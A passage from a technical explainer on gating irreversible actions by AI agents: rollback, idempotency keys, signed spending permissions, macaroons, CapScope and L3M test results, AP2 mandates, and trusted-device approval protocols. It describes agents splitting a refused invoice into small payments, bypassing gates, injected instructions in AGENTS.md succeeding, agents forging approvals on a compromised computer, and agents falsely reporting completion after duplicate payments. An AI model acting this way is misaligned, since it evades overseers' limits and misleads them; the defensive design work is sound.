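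The rollback results are more convincing. After scripted failures, Cordon undid the agent's changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15 trials. Work could resume in none of the trials after restoring files with Git, which left a median of 73 differences, and in 12 after a more thorough Git clean-up. When an approver accepted everything, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Approvals must therefore have come within seconds, faster than most business owners would answer. Agents did about as well on ordinary benchmark tasks with Cordon as without it.

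Cordon cannot recall a message after releasing it. Staging also doesn't suit tasks where the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

The last method is compensation, a second action that makes up for the first. Database researchers have used it since the 1980s in sagas, which are chains of steps that usually each have their own remedy. *Semantic transactions*, a blog post about agent runtimes, describes how a saga handles a step with no remedy, called the pivot. If something fails before the pivot, the system runs the remedies in reverse order. After the pivot, it can only retry the remaining steps until they succeed. The firm would therefore match the invoice to an order and enter it in the ledger first, and pay only when both have worked. Compensation repairs the accounts but does not erase what happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counts a refunded double charge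 as a failure because the customer was still charged twice.

### How the gate fails

**An effect can bypass the gate.** This breaks the "only path" requirement, which security engineers call complete mediation. Zhang argues that the check has to sit at the component that accesses the resource, because a confirmation step wrapped around a tool protects only that tool. The UT Austin slides give the example of a grading program that contacts the university's course system directly, without a tool call, so the agent's permission rules never apply. For the small firm, complete mediation means keeping the bank key and storage credentials only inside the gate.

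Comparing the log with what changed can reveal a bypass afterwards. Metere tried this in 27,000 simulated runs, four-fifths of them with a planted fault, and the comparison made no mistakes. This is limited evidence because the planted faults were the kinds the comparison is defined to catch. The comparison checks the operation and the target but not the content, so a payment of the wrong amount to the right supplier would pass.

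**The gate can put an action in the wrong class.** During the review of tool labels, an AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. Database queries that begin with SELECT normally only read data, but they can call functions that change it. Shell commands are harder to classify because software can interpret them only imperfectly. Chen and colleagues describe a routine-looking helper command that added a line to a file controlling remote logins.

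Treating unknown calls as irreversible is the right default, but classifying actions more finely doesn't necessarily reduce the number of confirmation requests. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a crude rule requiring confirmation before every write would have stopped harmless runs 1,895 times, slightly less often than their own system. Their system stopped all 29 of the attack actions they could trace, while the crude rule stopped 18, and that difference came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

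**The undo may never have been tested.** The failed backup at the Swedish television production is one example. Waghmare and Sufi found a subtler case in their own registry, where they had labelled a Git commit as restorable. When they committed during a merge and followed the documented undo, it restored the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge. An undo should count only after somebody has used it on a copy of the real system and checked that it leaves other people's later work intact.

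**A retry can carry out the action twice.** Li gave nine recent models tasks in simulated services and made some of the requests fail. When a payment had gone through but the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and sent another request. Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates unless the maximum delay of a request is known. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

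The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request. The receiving service carries out at most one request with a given key. When Li's services accepted keys for every kind of write, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key out of the first request or changed it on the retry.

The gate should therefore create the key itself. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, restored an agent to a point just before a payment it had already made. In all 10 trials, the agent generated a new reference number and paid again. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, estimate that 24.6% of recoveries from naturally occurring failures in agents' code did harm, two thirds of it by duplicating something. In their small pilot, having the model supply identifiers made no detectable difference, because the model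 gave the repeated operation a new identifier. A gate that stores one key with each held request avoids this problem when it retries the request itself. It also needs a rule against paying the same invoice number twice, in case the agent resubmits the invoice as a new request.

Restoring an agent can also bring back used approvals. Zheng and colleagues reused an approval for deleting one customer's data to delete another's. The reuse worked when the server checked only the signature, but failed when it kept its own list of used approvals.

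### The firm's three requests

The server restart is hard to classify. The server comes back by itself, but customers can't get back the minute they lost. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to a system's availability in R3, where their default is to ask every time. With the illustrative loss of $50 used earlier, asking would waste the approver's time. Reversibility and severity are separate questions, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, and the firm can reasonably let the agent restart this server without asking.

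The $4,800 payment is irreversible by Metere's test. Holding it until an evening payment run would give someone time to spot a mistake, but the gate should still require authority before releasing it.

Deleting the last backup is also irreversible, unless the storage provider delays deletion. A delay helps less here than with a live database, because nobody notices a missing backup until the original fails. The gate should therefore hold the request until somebody approves it, even if deletion is delayed.

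## Signed policy capabilities: permission given in advance for a class of actions

If the gate holds every invoice until the owner responds, the owner has to deal with every payment again. A signed policy capability lets the owner approve a class of payments once, in advance. The gate then carries out any request that fits the signed permission without further approval.

### What the permission contains

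The industry has no standard format for these permissions. Ganesan (2026) calls them mandates in *Agent Authenticator*, Zhang calls them "envelopes" in PunkGo, and their fields only partly overlap. The small firm's payments would need roughly the following fields, shown with invented figures.

| Field | Purpose | The firm's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The key whose signature the gate accepts | The owner's key |
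| Agent's key | Makes a stolen copy useless without the matching private key | The operations agent's public key |
| Gate | Says where the permission is valid | The payments gate |
| Action | The operation allowed | Pay an invoice |
| Target | Who or what the action may affect | Five suppliers, each with a fixed account number |
| Value limits | Caps on one use and on running totals | $500 a payment, $2,000 a day |
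| Count | The maximum number of uses | None set |
| Expiry | When the permission starts and stops | Monday to Friday of one week |
| Delegation | Whether the agent may pass on a narrower version | No |
| Fresh approval | Actions that still need a person's answer each time | Changing a supplier's account number |
| Serial number | Lets the gate count uses and the owner revoke | 0117 |

The target has to include the account number. Someone who forges an invoice will probably use a real supplier's name, and a permission that listed only names would let the payment through.

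The agent's key protects against thefts like the one at PocketOS, where the token in the stray file worked for whoever found it. If the private key is kept in a secure chip or a separate program, someone who copies the permission still lacks the key and can't use it.

### Issue, use and revocation

The owner reads a plain-language version of the permission and signs it on a device the agent doesn't control (the next section covers what such a device needs). The gate stores the signed permission. The permission contains nothing secret, so the agent can keep a copy too.

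To pay an invoice, the harness asks the gate for a nonce. It then sends the request, the permission and a signature over the request and the nonce, made with the agent's key. The gate runs a check like this one:

```
decide(request r, permission p):
  refuse if p's signature does not match a registered issuer key
  refuse if p names another gate, or the issuer has revoked p
  refuse if the current time is outside p's dates
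  refuse if r's signature does not match the agent's key in p
  refuse if r's nonce is not an unused one from this gate
  hold for the approver if p lists r.action under fresh approval
  refuse if r.action or r.target is not on p's lists
  refuse if r.amount <= 0 or r.amount > p.payment_limit
  in one indivisible step:
      refuse if spent_today + reserved_today + r.amount > p.daily_limit
      refuse if spent_total + reserved_total + r.amount > p.total_limit
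      refuse if uses + 1 > p.max_uses
      add r.amount to both reserved sums, and 1 to uses
  carry out r
  if it succeeded:        move r.amount from reserved to spent
  if it definitely failed: release the reservation
  if nobody can tell:     keep the reservation until a person finds out
```

A limit that the owner left blank is skipped. The test for a positive amount prevents a negative payment from lowering the running total and allowing more spending.

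The gate has to count uses, because the signed text looks equally valid on its first use and its fiftieth. It also has to reserve money before spending it. Suppose the gate has paid three $480 bills today, $1,440 in all, and two more arrive at once. If it checked both before recording either, each would appear to fit under the $2,000 limit, and the day's total would reach $2,400. PunkGo applies the same rule to its envelopes, requiring the amount spent plus the amount reserved for pending requests to stay within the budget. Dakota, a payments company, also counts payments that an agent has scheduled but not yet made, each in the period when it falls due.

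Revocation is harder, because a signature stays valid after the signer changes their mind. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) list four remedies in *Macaroons*: credentials that expire very quickly, fresh evidence required with each use, an outside list that the checker consults, and credentials in several parts that the holder has to collect again. A firm with one gate can use the list. The owner sends the gate a signed revocation with the capability's serial number, and the gate refuses the next request. This does not affect payments already at the bank.

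### How the refused invoice gets paid anyway

On Monday the agent presents the $4,800 invoice, and the gate refuses it because the limit is $500. The agent still has instructions to pay suppliers on time, so it may well try again with ten payments of $480.

Each of those is under $500. On Monday the gate approves four, totaling $1,920, and stops there because a fifth would bring the day's total to $2,400. It approves four more on Tuesday and the last two on Wednesday. The gate has followed its rules throughout, but the firm has paid in full an invoice that its limits were supposed to stop.

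An attacker wouldn't stop at one invoice. Twenty payments of $500 would use up the whole allowance, so the most the firm can lose in the week is 5 × $2,000 = $10,000. That total isn't written in the permission, and an owner who reads "$500" and "$2,000" could easily miss it. The fixed account numbers help somewhat, because the money would go to real suppliers, who would probably return an overpayment unless one of them was behind the fraud.

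If the daily limit applied to each supplier separately, the figure would be $50,000. Dakota therefore meters the two kinds of limit separately. According to its documentation, anyone who adds a payee to an existing permission must also set an overall ceiling, because otherwise each new payee adds a new budget.

The firm therefore needs a total cap. Suppose small bills from these suppliers normally add up to about $1,500 a week. With a cap of $2,500, the gate would allow five of the $480 payments and block the sixth, which is also a good time to alert the owner. The total cap sets the worst possible loss, and the smaller limits mostly determine how quickly it can happen.

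Even so, a cap doesn't stop an agent from splitting one invoice into ten payments. To prevent this, the gate has to check whether the payments belong to the same invoice without relying on what the agent reports.

### Narrowing without minting

Suppose the firm later lets the operations agent delegate hosting bills to a second agent, which needs a smaller permission. Requiring the owner to sign each such permission would remove much of the benefit of signing in advance, but if the operations agent can sign them, it can also sign larger ones.

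Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues designed as a replacement for the tokens that web services use, get around this with a keyed hash called an HMAC. An HMAC turns a key and a message into a short tag that nobody can compute without the key. The gate has a secret key *K*. It starts a macaroon with a random number *n* and the tag

*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*).

To add a condition, which the paper calls a caveat, the holder uses the current tag as the key for the next one:

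*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "supplier is the hosting company")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "amount is at most $200").

The second agent receives *n*, the two conditions and *t*₂. The gate recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the last tag with the one presented and checks that every condition holds. The second agent can add a third condition in the same way, without contacting the gate. It cannot remove the $200 limit, because that would require *t*₁, which it cannot work out from *t*₂. Adding "amount is at most $900" would not raise the limit, because both conditions would apply. The first agent still has *t*₀, so narrowing restricts only whoever receives the narrower version.

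A condition can also require proof from another service. For example, the firm could require recent confirmation that nobody has revoked the permission, or the owner's approval for certain payments.

A drawback of macaroons is that anyone who can check one can also mint one, because both require the key *K*. This hardly matters with a single gate, since whoever controls the gate has the bank key anyway. If several gates shared *K*, an intruder who broke into the weakest would gain authority at all of them. Ordinary signatures avoid this problem because the gates need only the owner's public key, and Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key variant of macaroons. In a talk on macaroons, Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

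In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) turn the difference between narrowing and minting into explicit rules for coding agents. Their program CapScope needs no signatures because it keeps permissions in a table that the model can't read or change. Each permission pairs a kind of effect (read, write or execute) with a test φ on the arguments, such as "the file is in this folder". One permission is no wider than another if both have the same kind of effect and every argument that passes the first permission's test also passes the second's.

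- **Mint** creates authority. Before the agent reads any file contents, a model looks at the user's request and the names of the project's files and proposes what the task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and freezes it as the ceiling for the task.
- **Derive** gives a sub-agent its permissions. From the set *C*′ that somebody requests, it keeps only those no wider than something in the ceiling *D*: {*c*′ ∈ *C*′ : *c*′ ⪯ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}. It drops the rest.
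- **Invoke** runs a tool call only if the agent making it has a permission that covers the call.

If an agent needs something outside the ceiling, CapScope can prompt the user for approval, and the user's approval counts as a fresh Mint. The model cannot approve its own request.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, with a malicious instruction in one of five places, such as a README file or the output of a test. They compared four arrangements, running each 75 times. All used the model qwen3.5-flash, and no user was available to approve anything.

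| Arrangement | Malicious action went through | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions was almost useless because the malicious actions were ordinary ones, like editing a project file. The shared policy had to permit everything any agent in the task needed. Under CapScope, the agent that ran the tests and read the poisoned output had no permission to edit the source. The model still proposed the malicious action in 34 of the 75 runs.

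All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace such cases to permissions wider than the job needed, or to injected text that influenced which permissions one agent requested for another. Some of the extra time came from agents that kept retrying after a refusal, and five runs hit the 15-minute limit. In two of the seven failed repairs, the ceiling left out a permission the job required.

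The tests used small tasks and a single model, but the gap between 33 and 3 is large. It may not carry over fully to invoices. CapScope did well because the agent that read the hostile text rarely needed the dangerous permission, but any agent that pays an invoice has to act on an amount that came from the invoice.

Comparing permissions one at a time, as Derive does, also fails to limit total spending. A permission to spend $2,000 a day is no wider than its $2,000 parent, but five copies together allow $10,000 a day. An agent that delegates therefore has to divide its spending limit among the permissions it issues.

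### What L3M proves and what it leaves to the build

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) divides budgets in this way and gives a machine-checked proof of part of the result. L3M is a runtime for agents written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs. A person writes a "grant" for the first agent. When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of authority in its grant, such as a set of folders or a list of web hosts, and every file or network operation takes a token as an argument. These tokens are program values, not signed documents, but they follow the same rules for minting and narrowing.

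Several of the theorems correspond to things a signed permission should guarantee:

- When an agent starts a child, the child's grant never exceeds its parent's, and no agent can issue a grant to itself.
- L3M creates a token only for authority that the grant contains.
- Under the default settings, a tool whose effects cannot be undone and have no token limiting them always goes to review.
- When a parent lends budget to its children, the children's limits plus what the parent has left add up to no more than the parent's limit.

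The budget theorem covers a single batch of loans. Extending it to a whole run, with later loans and repayments, requires a further proof. L3M's budget counts calls to the model, not dollars.

Everything else depends on tokens being impossible to forge, which the proofs don't show. L3M relies on its build process to prevent forgery. Only the module that defines a token can construct one, and a checking program rejects any code that tries to construct one elsewhere. Users therefore have to trust that program, the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and a small amount of C code. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but have not proved, that the individual checks together make the system safe.

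L3M also runs some irreversible actions without review. Pushing code to a server can't be undone, but L3M treats it as "tame" if the token specifies the server, because a person approved that server when writing the grant. The owner accepts a similar trade-off with five named suppliers. This kind of approval limits where things go but not what they contain, so an agent that can read a secret key can put it in a file and push that file to an approved server.

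Agents complete fewer tasks when they are limited to approved tools. On 37 programming tasks, Claude Opus 5's success rate within three attempts was 27.0% with only L3M's tame tools and 41.7% when it could also type commands without review. The rate was 59.5% in Claude Code with every permission check switched off, though Anthropic has had much longer to tune Claude Code.

### Mandates for agents and for shoppers

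Ganesan's design puts a program called the authenticator between the agent and the services it uses. The authenticator runs outside the agent's account and keeps a separate key for each service in secure hardware. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so there are no test results.

The owner signs a mandate with a passkey, the kind of key a phone or laptop uses to log in to websites without a password. A passkey signs a challenge, normally a random number from the website. Ganesan uses the hash of the mandate as the challenge instead, so existing phones need no changes.

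The mandate names the agent's key, the services and actions it covers, the actions that need fresh approval, the expiry date, whether the agent may delegate, and how well hardware must protect the key. When the agent wants to act, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record of the action. The service's address comes from the live network connection, never from the model, so an injected instruction can't be used to get a signature for a lookalike site. The service then repeats the important checks. If the mandate allows delegation, the child mandate may cover only a subset of the parent's services and actions, must expire no later than the parent, and must require at least as much protection for the key.

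Each signed record also contains a counter that has to increase. If it doesn't, somebody has probably copied the key, and the service revokes it. The counter only counts signatures, and Ganesan's list of fields has no running total of dollars, so the ten $480 payments would need a separate limit. The design also assumes that the attacker has no administrator rights on the machine, so the small firm would first have to stop running its agent under the administrator's account.

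Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a specification for agents that shop on somebody's behalf. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates version 0.2 to 28 April 2026, when Google also handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Version 0.2 still appears to be the latest. FARIGATE, a small vendor whose gate implements it, plans to look again when 0.3 is released.

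AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes open mandates, which give permission in advance, from closed mandates, which cover one exact purchase. The user uses a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, to approve a set of constraints for the open mandate, which also includes the agent's public key. Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs a closed mandate and presents both mandates. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment credential check the closed mandate against the open one. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available constraints, including permitted payees, a range for the amount, conditions for repeated use and a total budget.

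So AP2 has the total cap that the firm's first draft lacked, but its protection against reuse is weak. To stop an agent from making several purchases with one open mandate, AP2 forbids it to present another purchase until it has received a rejection of the last one. But the same document warns that "the Agent itself is a potential attacker", and an attacker will ignore the rule. The credential company is much better placed to count purchases because it receives a receipt for each payment.

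Card payments are further behind. In October, EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, was still developing its own way to share what a consumer had authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### Registering the exact document in advance

The narrowest class contains a single action. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, use single-action permissions for agents that sign documents and code with a key in a secure chip. Such a chip keeps the key from being stolen but will sign whatever reaches it.

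Before the agent starts and can read anything that might mislead it, the operator computes the SHA-256 hash of the document to be signed and registers it with a program that controls access to the signing chip. The agent has no tool for registering hashes. When it later asks for a signature, the program hashes the document it receives and rejects the request if the result differs from the registered hash. Registering a new hash replaces the old one, so no forgotten approval stays valid. A separate quota limits how many signatures the agent can get in a session.

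This works only if the operator already has the document. Sambrook and Sovio compare two jobs for a coding agent. In one, the operator has reviewed a finished patch and wants the agent to apply it exactly, so there is a file to hash. In the other, the agent has to find and fix a bug itself, so there is no patch to hash yet. The operator can't register an approximate version either, because any change to the file changes the hash.

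The firm has the same difficulty with invoices. It could register next month's rent, since it knows the payee and the amount, but not a hosting bill whose amount depends on usage. L3M uses registered hashes for build instructions, where they fit well because a person approves the hash of a file they have read, and any later edit cancels the approval.

Sambrook and Sovio ran 144 attacks against three models. Without the protections 18.1% succeeded, and with them none did. In 108 of the attacks, the attacker tried to get the wrong document signed, which the hash comparison always prevents if the program works as written. The other 36 tried to steal the key and failed because there was no key file.

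When no hash was registered, a second model judged whether each request matched what the user had asked for. It blocked every attempt to substitute a file called `appendix_b.txt` for `contract.txt`, but none of the 60 attempts in which the attackers named their file `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that such requests have to go to a person. No attacks succeeded in their tests of that step, but only because nobody answered and the requests timed out, so the tests don't show that a person would have caught the substitution.

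### Conditions that other systems confirm

Most invoices fall between a known document and a broad class. The firm can't predict them, but it can specify what must be true before the agent pays. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that the agent collect signed facts from independent systems and present them to the gate. Salfeld-Nebgen calls these facts attestations, although they need not be rooted in hardware.

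1. The agent declares what it wants to do. The gate replies with a random identifier and a list of the facts it requires.
2. The agent asks each source for its fact. The source signs the fact together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The gate checks every signature, identifier and expiry time, and refuses if a fact is missing.
4. The gate applies a fixed rule to the facts and either acts or refuses.

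In one of the paper's examples, an agent may release new software only if the test system reports passing tests and at least 80% coverage, two reviewers have approved the code, and a scanner has found no serious vulnerabilities. The agent carries the evidence but cannot fabricate it, because it has none of the signing keys. The identifier prevents the agent from reusing last week's test results.

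The firm could use this against splitting. Its accounting system would sign the invoice's full amount and payment status, and the gate would compare the full amount, not the payment amount, with the $500 limit. All ten $480 payments would then fail. But the reliability of a signed fact depends on how well the firm controls who can write to its source. If the agent enters invoices into the accounting system itself, it can enter ten invoices for $480, and the system will sign each one.

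Facts can also go out of date between the check and the action. Suppose the firm allows its agent to delete a backup whenever the storage provider confirms that another one exists. If two backups remain and the agent requests both deletions at once, each request comes with a true, freshly signed fact, but carrying out both leaves the firm with no backups. Short expiry times reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. For deletions, the gate should handle one request at a time and ask for the fact again immediately before acting, which Salfeld-Nebgen also suggests for facts that can change abruptly.

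### How advance permission fails

The most common mistake is probably defining the class too widely. Owners find it easier to write "pay suppliers" than to list five account numbers. They also notice an overly narrow permission at once because work stops, whereas an overly wide one causes no trouble until somebody exploits it. It is safer to start narrow and widen the class after refusals, although each wider version is a new permission that needs the same care as the original.

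An agent can also pursue a harmful goal through different kinds of action. For example, it might switch off a volume's backup schedule, then delete the volume a week later. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that checking each action separately does not prevent this. A total cap doesn't help either, because the actions share no quantity to add up. The best remedy is to exclude the enabling step, here the change to the schedule, from every advance permission.

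Permissions become stale. If the firm changes its hosting company in March but leaves the old one on the list, a forged "final invoice" in the old company's name still matches in June. Weekly expiry prevents this only if the owner reads the list before each renewal.

Until a revocation takes effect, the agent can keep spending up to the permission's limit. If the owner revokes the permission on Tuesday morning but the gate doesn't update its list until midnight, the agent can still spend Tuesday's $2,000. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival framework from a banking-standards group, argues that under AP2, removing an agent from an approved list takes a manual update at every payment processor. That criticism uses mandate names from an earlier version of AP2, and the short expiry times that version 0.2 recommends would reduce the delay.

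Limits also fail when gates don't share a counter. If the firm runs a second payments gate for reliability, and the permission is valid at both, the agent can spend $2,000 a day at each, for a total of $20,000 in the week. Nonces don't prevent this, because each gate issues its own. Restoring a gate from Monday's backup has a similar effect, because the gate loses its record of Tuesday's payments. The firm can name one gate in each permission, give each gate half the budget, or make both gates use a common counter and refuse payments when they can't reach it. For a small firm, naming one gate is simplest.

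None of these checks helps if the owner signs a policy without understanding it. L3M will enforce a grant that gives one agent both private source code and access to any website, and Eisenach and colleagues say the software cannot make the human's choice a good one. Policies are harder to judge than single payments because their consequences depend on how limits combine, as with the $10,000. The signing screen could calculate that figure and show it at the top. It could also test the draft policy against last month's requests and list the payments it would have allowed without asking the owner. Most owners would find that list easier to assess than a table of fields.

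## What a confirmation channel needs when the agent controls the user's computer

The owner must sign both the weekly payment permission and the $4,800 invoice that it doesn't cover. Suppose the owner signs on the office computer, where the agent also runs. If the agent has taken over that computer, it can display a $480 bill and submit the $4,800 one, because the owner's click approves whatever the computer sends.

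Breckenridge and colleagues assume this worst case and work out what a confirmation channel needs in order to still work. They call a protocol that meets these requirements "inalienable human-in-the-loop", or I-HITL. Their assumption is harsher than most incidents so far, including the PocketOS deletion. They defend it on the grounds that agents have already escaped sandboxes through configuration mistakes, and that language models can find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. A protocol that works under this assumption also works when the agent controls less.

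### Four parties and four kinds of channel

The model has three parties and an optional fourth:

- **H**, the human, is the approver.
- **P**, the platform, is the computer that the agent controls.
- **S**, the service, is the gate. The model assumes that it is honest and carries out exactly the action that H approved.
- **T**, the trusted entity, is honest, outside the agent's control, and able to keep secrets and do cryptography. It is usually a device, such as a phone or a hardware wallet (a small gadget that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency), but it could also be a bank branch that the approver visits.

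H and S cannot communicate directly, so their messages pass through P unless T carries them. The method of drawing parties as points and channels as labelled arrows comes from *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015), which studied online banking and internet voting on compromised computers. That paper treated each of the device's channels as either fully secure or fully insecure. Breckenridge and colleagues allow four labels, which lets them distinguish different kinds of device.

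| Channel | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent write to it? | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure (ins) | Yes | Yes, and it can alter messages | A shared whiteboard |
| Authentic (auth) | Yes | No | A signed public notice |
| Confidential (conf) | No | It can add messages of its own | A locked letterbox |
| Secure (sec) | No | No | A talk in a closed room |

The agent can delay or drop messages on all four, so no protocol can guarantee that an approval arrives. If the gate fails closed, a lost approval only prevents the action.

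An I-HITL protocol has three procedures. Enroll gives the gate a verification key *vk*. Approve(*m*) gives it a proof π that the human approved *m*, the exact action. Verify(*vk*, *m*, π) returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. The protocol has to meet two goals:

- **Completeness.** If everybody follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the human agrees to *m*, the gate ends up with a proof for which Verify returns 1.
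- **Approval-binding.** Whatever the agent does, it can produce a valid proof for an action only if the human saw a request for that action and approved it.

The first goal is needed to rule out useless protocols, such as a gate that refuses everything, which would still meet the second goal. Approval-binding also covers enrolment, so the agent must not be able to register its own key. Approval-binding doesn't prevent an approval from being reused, so *m* has to include a nonce.

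### Why three parties are not enough

Theorem 4 in the paper establishes that no protocol between H, P and S alone can meet both goals. Take any such protocol that is complete. The agent defeats it like this:

1. It runs a program that does what the protocol tells the owner to do. The protocol is public and the owner starts with no secrets, so the agent has everything it needs to write this program.
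2. During enrolment, it passes every message meant for the owner to the program instead, and sends the gate whatever the program answers.
3. It requests the $4,800 payment. When the gate asks for approval, the agent tells the program that the owner's answer is yes.
4. The gate receives exactly the messages it would have received from a real owner who agreed. Because the protocol is complete, the gate accepts them.

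The real owner saw nothing, so the protocol isn't approval-binding. This holds whatever the protocol asks the owner to do, as long as the agent can compute the owner's answer. A second dialog box, a waiting period and a rule that the owner must type the volume's name all fail in the same way, and the theorem would hold even for an owner who could do cryptography in their head. The proof wouldn't cover a puzzle that people can solve and models can't, but the firm's bank account would then be protected only as long as no model learned to solve it.

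### Passwords and printed codes

Real owners start with secrets, such as passwords, but the proof assumes they don't. Basin and colleagues drop that assumption and find that two secrets shared in advance between a person and a server are enough to send one message securely, because the person can send the first secret to stand for the second. This works only once, because the agent reads the first secret as the owner types it. Basin and colleagues think such protocols matter little in practice, because people would read single-use secrets off a sheet of paper, which they count as a trusted device.

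An ordinary password is much weaker, because the same password approves everything. The agent can wait until the owner types it for a $480 bill and then use it for the $4,800 invoice. Cleverer passwords don't fix this. *Human Computing for Handling Strong Corruptions in Authenticated Key Exchange* (Boldyreva, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents login protocols in which the person does part of the computation. If someone logs in once from a fully compromised computer, their past and future sessions from uncompromised computers stay secure. The protocols don't protect the session on the compromised computer, which is the session the agent would use to get its payment approved.

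A printed sheet can work if each code stands for one action. Basin and colleagues give the example of code voting, where the election authority sends each voter a sheet with a random code beside each candidate. The voter types a code into an untrusted computer, which cannot work out which candidate the code represents or replace it with another candidate's code. The small firm's storage provider could mail the owner a similar sheet, with one code beside "delete the last backup of volume A". Typing that code would permit only that deletion. A plain list of numbered codes would not work, because the agent could use the next code to approve any action.

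The sheet covers only actions that somebody could list in advance, which excludes an invoice for an unpredictable amount. The owner could spell out any message in code words, but Basin and colleagues consider this unrealistic "except in isolated military contexts", so for most approvals the firm needs an electronic device.

### What the trusted device has to provide

Adding a device achieves nothing if the agent can stand in for it. Theorem 7 gives the exact requirement. Write ℓ(X→Y) for the label on the channel from X to Y. A protocol that is both complete and approval-binding exists if and only if

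(i) ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}, and

(ii) ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec}.

The device must either show the human something the agent cannot read or receive from the human something the agent cannot forge. The link between the device and the gate must likewise let the gate send the device something the agent cannot read, or let the device send the gate something the agent cannot forge.

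Both conditions are needed to stop the attack on three parties. If (i) fails, the agent can read everything the device shows the owner and forge everything the owner sends back, so it can impersonate the owner to the real device. If (ii) fails, the agent can also impersonate the device, and the gate enrols a key that the agent made.

The channel's requirements are weaker because a confirmation doesn't have to be secret. The agent requested the action, such as a payment, so it is allowed to know what the owner is approving. Basin and colleagues prove that a person who wants to send a server an arbitrary secret message has to enter it on the trusted device. If the message only has to be genuine, a device with a display and no keys can be enough.

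### Enrolling a device and approving the invoice

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the conditions are sufficient by constructing two ways to enrol and two ways to approve, any pairing of which works. The simpler enrolment uses an authentic channel from the device to the gate:

1. The device generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the gate.
2. The gate stores the key it receives as *vk*.

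The message may travel through the agent's computer, as long as the gate can verify that it came from the device. The agent can block the message but can't substitute a key of its own.

One of the approval procedures needs only a screen that the agent can't read. For the invoice, it goes like this:

1. The gate sends *m* (the supplier, the account number, $4,800 and a nonce) to the device by way of the office computer.
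2. The device makes up a fresh code *c*, records it together with *m*, and shows both on its screen.
3. If the owner agrees, the owner types *m* and *c* into the office computer, which forwards them to the device.
4. The device looks for a record with that action and that code. If it finds one, it signs *m*, and the gate checks the signature against *vk*.

The agent can safely relay the owner's answer at step 3 because it receives the code only after the owner has agreed, and the code works only for that payment. If the agent changes the amount to $48,000 at step 1, the device shows $48,000 and the owner withholds the code. If the agent somehow puts a false request on the device's screen, the code in that request matches no record.

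The proof assumes that an attacker cannot guess a code. With enough attempts, an attacker could guess a six-digit code, so a real device also has to limit the number of attempts.

In the other approval procedure, the owner enters *m* on the device through an input the agent can't forge. The device then signs *m*, so no code is needed.

### Who else could hold the key

Whether a real product meets condition (ii) depends on its secret key, about which the gate needs to know two things.

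The first is whether the key is attested, meaning that the device can prove it generated the key internally. Without that proof, the gate can't distinguish the owner's device from a program the agent wrote, and both channels count as insecure. A secret that the gate generates and sends to the device can't be attested, because attestation covers only keys that the device created.

The gate must also check whether the owner can copy the key. Many cryptocurrency wallets show their owner a list of words that can rebuild the key if the wallet breaks. Breckenridge and colleagues call such a key "extractable", and one that the owner can't copy or otherwise hand over "encumbered". An attested, extractable key is good enough as long as the owner keeps the words away from the agent. The gate can't check that, so if the owner can't be trusted, it must accept only an encumbered key. A key that software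 on the computer can take without the owner's help is inadequate whether or not the owner can be trusted.

### Why a button needs a screen

Condition (i) depends on the parts of the device that the owner sees and touches. A display is trusted if the agent cannot show a false request on it or imitate it convincingly. It is private if the agent cannot read it. A display can have either property without the other. For example, a phone's display can be trusted but not private, because accessibility tools, which agents often use to operate other apps, can read the screen.

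An input is trusted if the agent cannot operate it through software. The office computer's keyboard and an ordinary phone's touchscreen are not trusted, because accessibility tools can operate both. Buttons on a separate device are usually trusted. Breckenridge and colleagues also distinguish keypads, which let the owner enter any message, from confirmations, which convey a single bit per request. The table lists the combinations that meet condition (i).

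| Display | Input the agent can operate | Trusted button | Trusted keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trusted nor private | No | No | Yes |
| Private only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted and private | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Either a private display or a keypad alone is always enough. The device can show a code on the display, and an owner who types "$4,800" on the keypad has stated the amount regardless of what other screens show.

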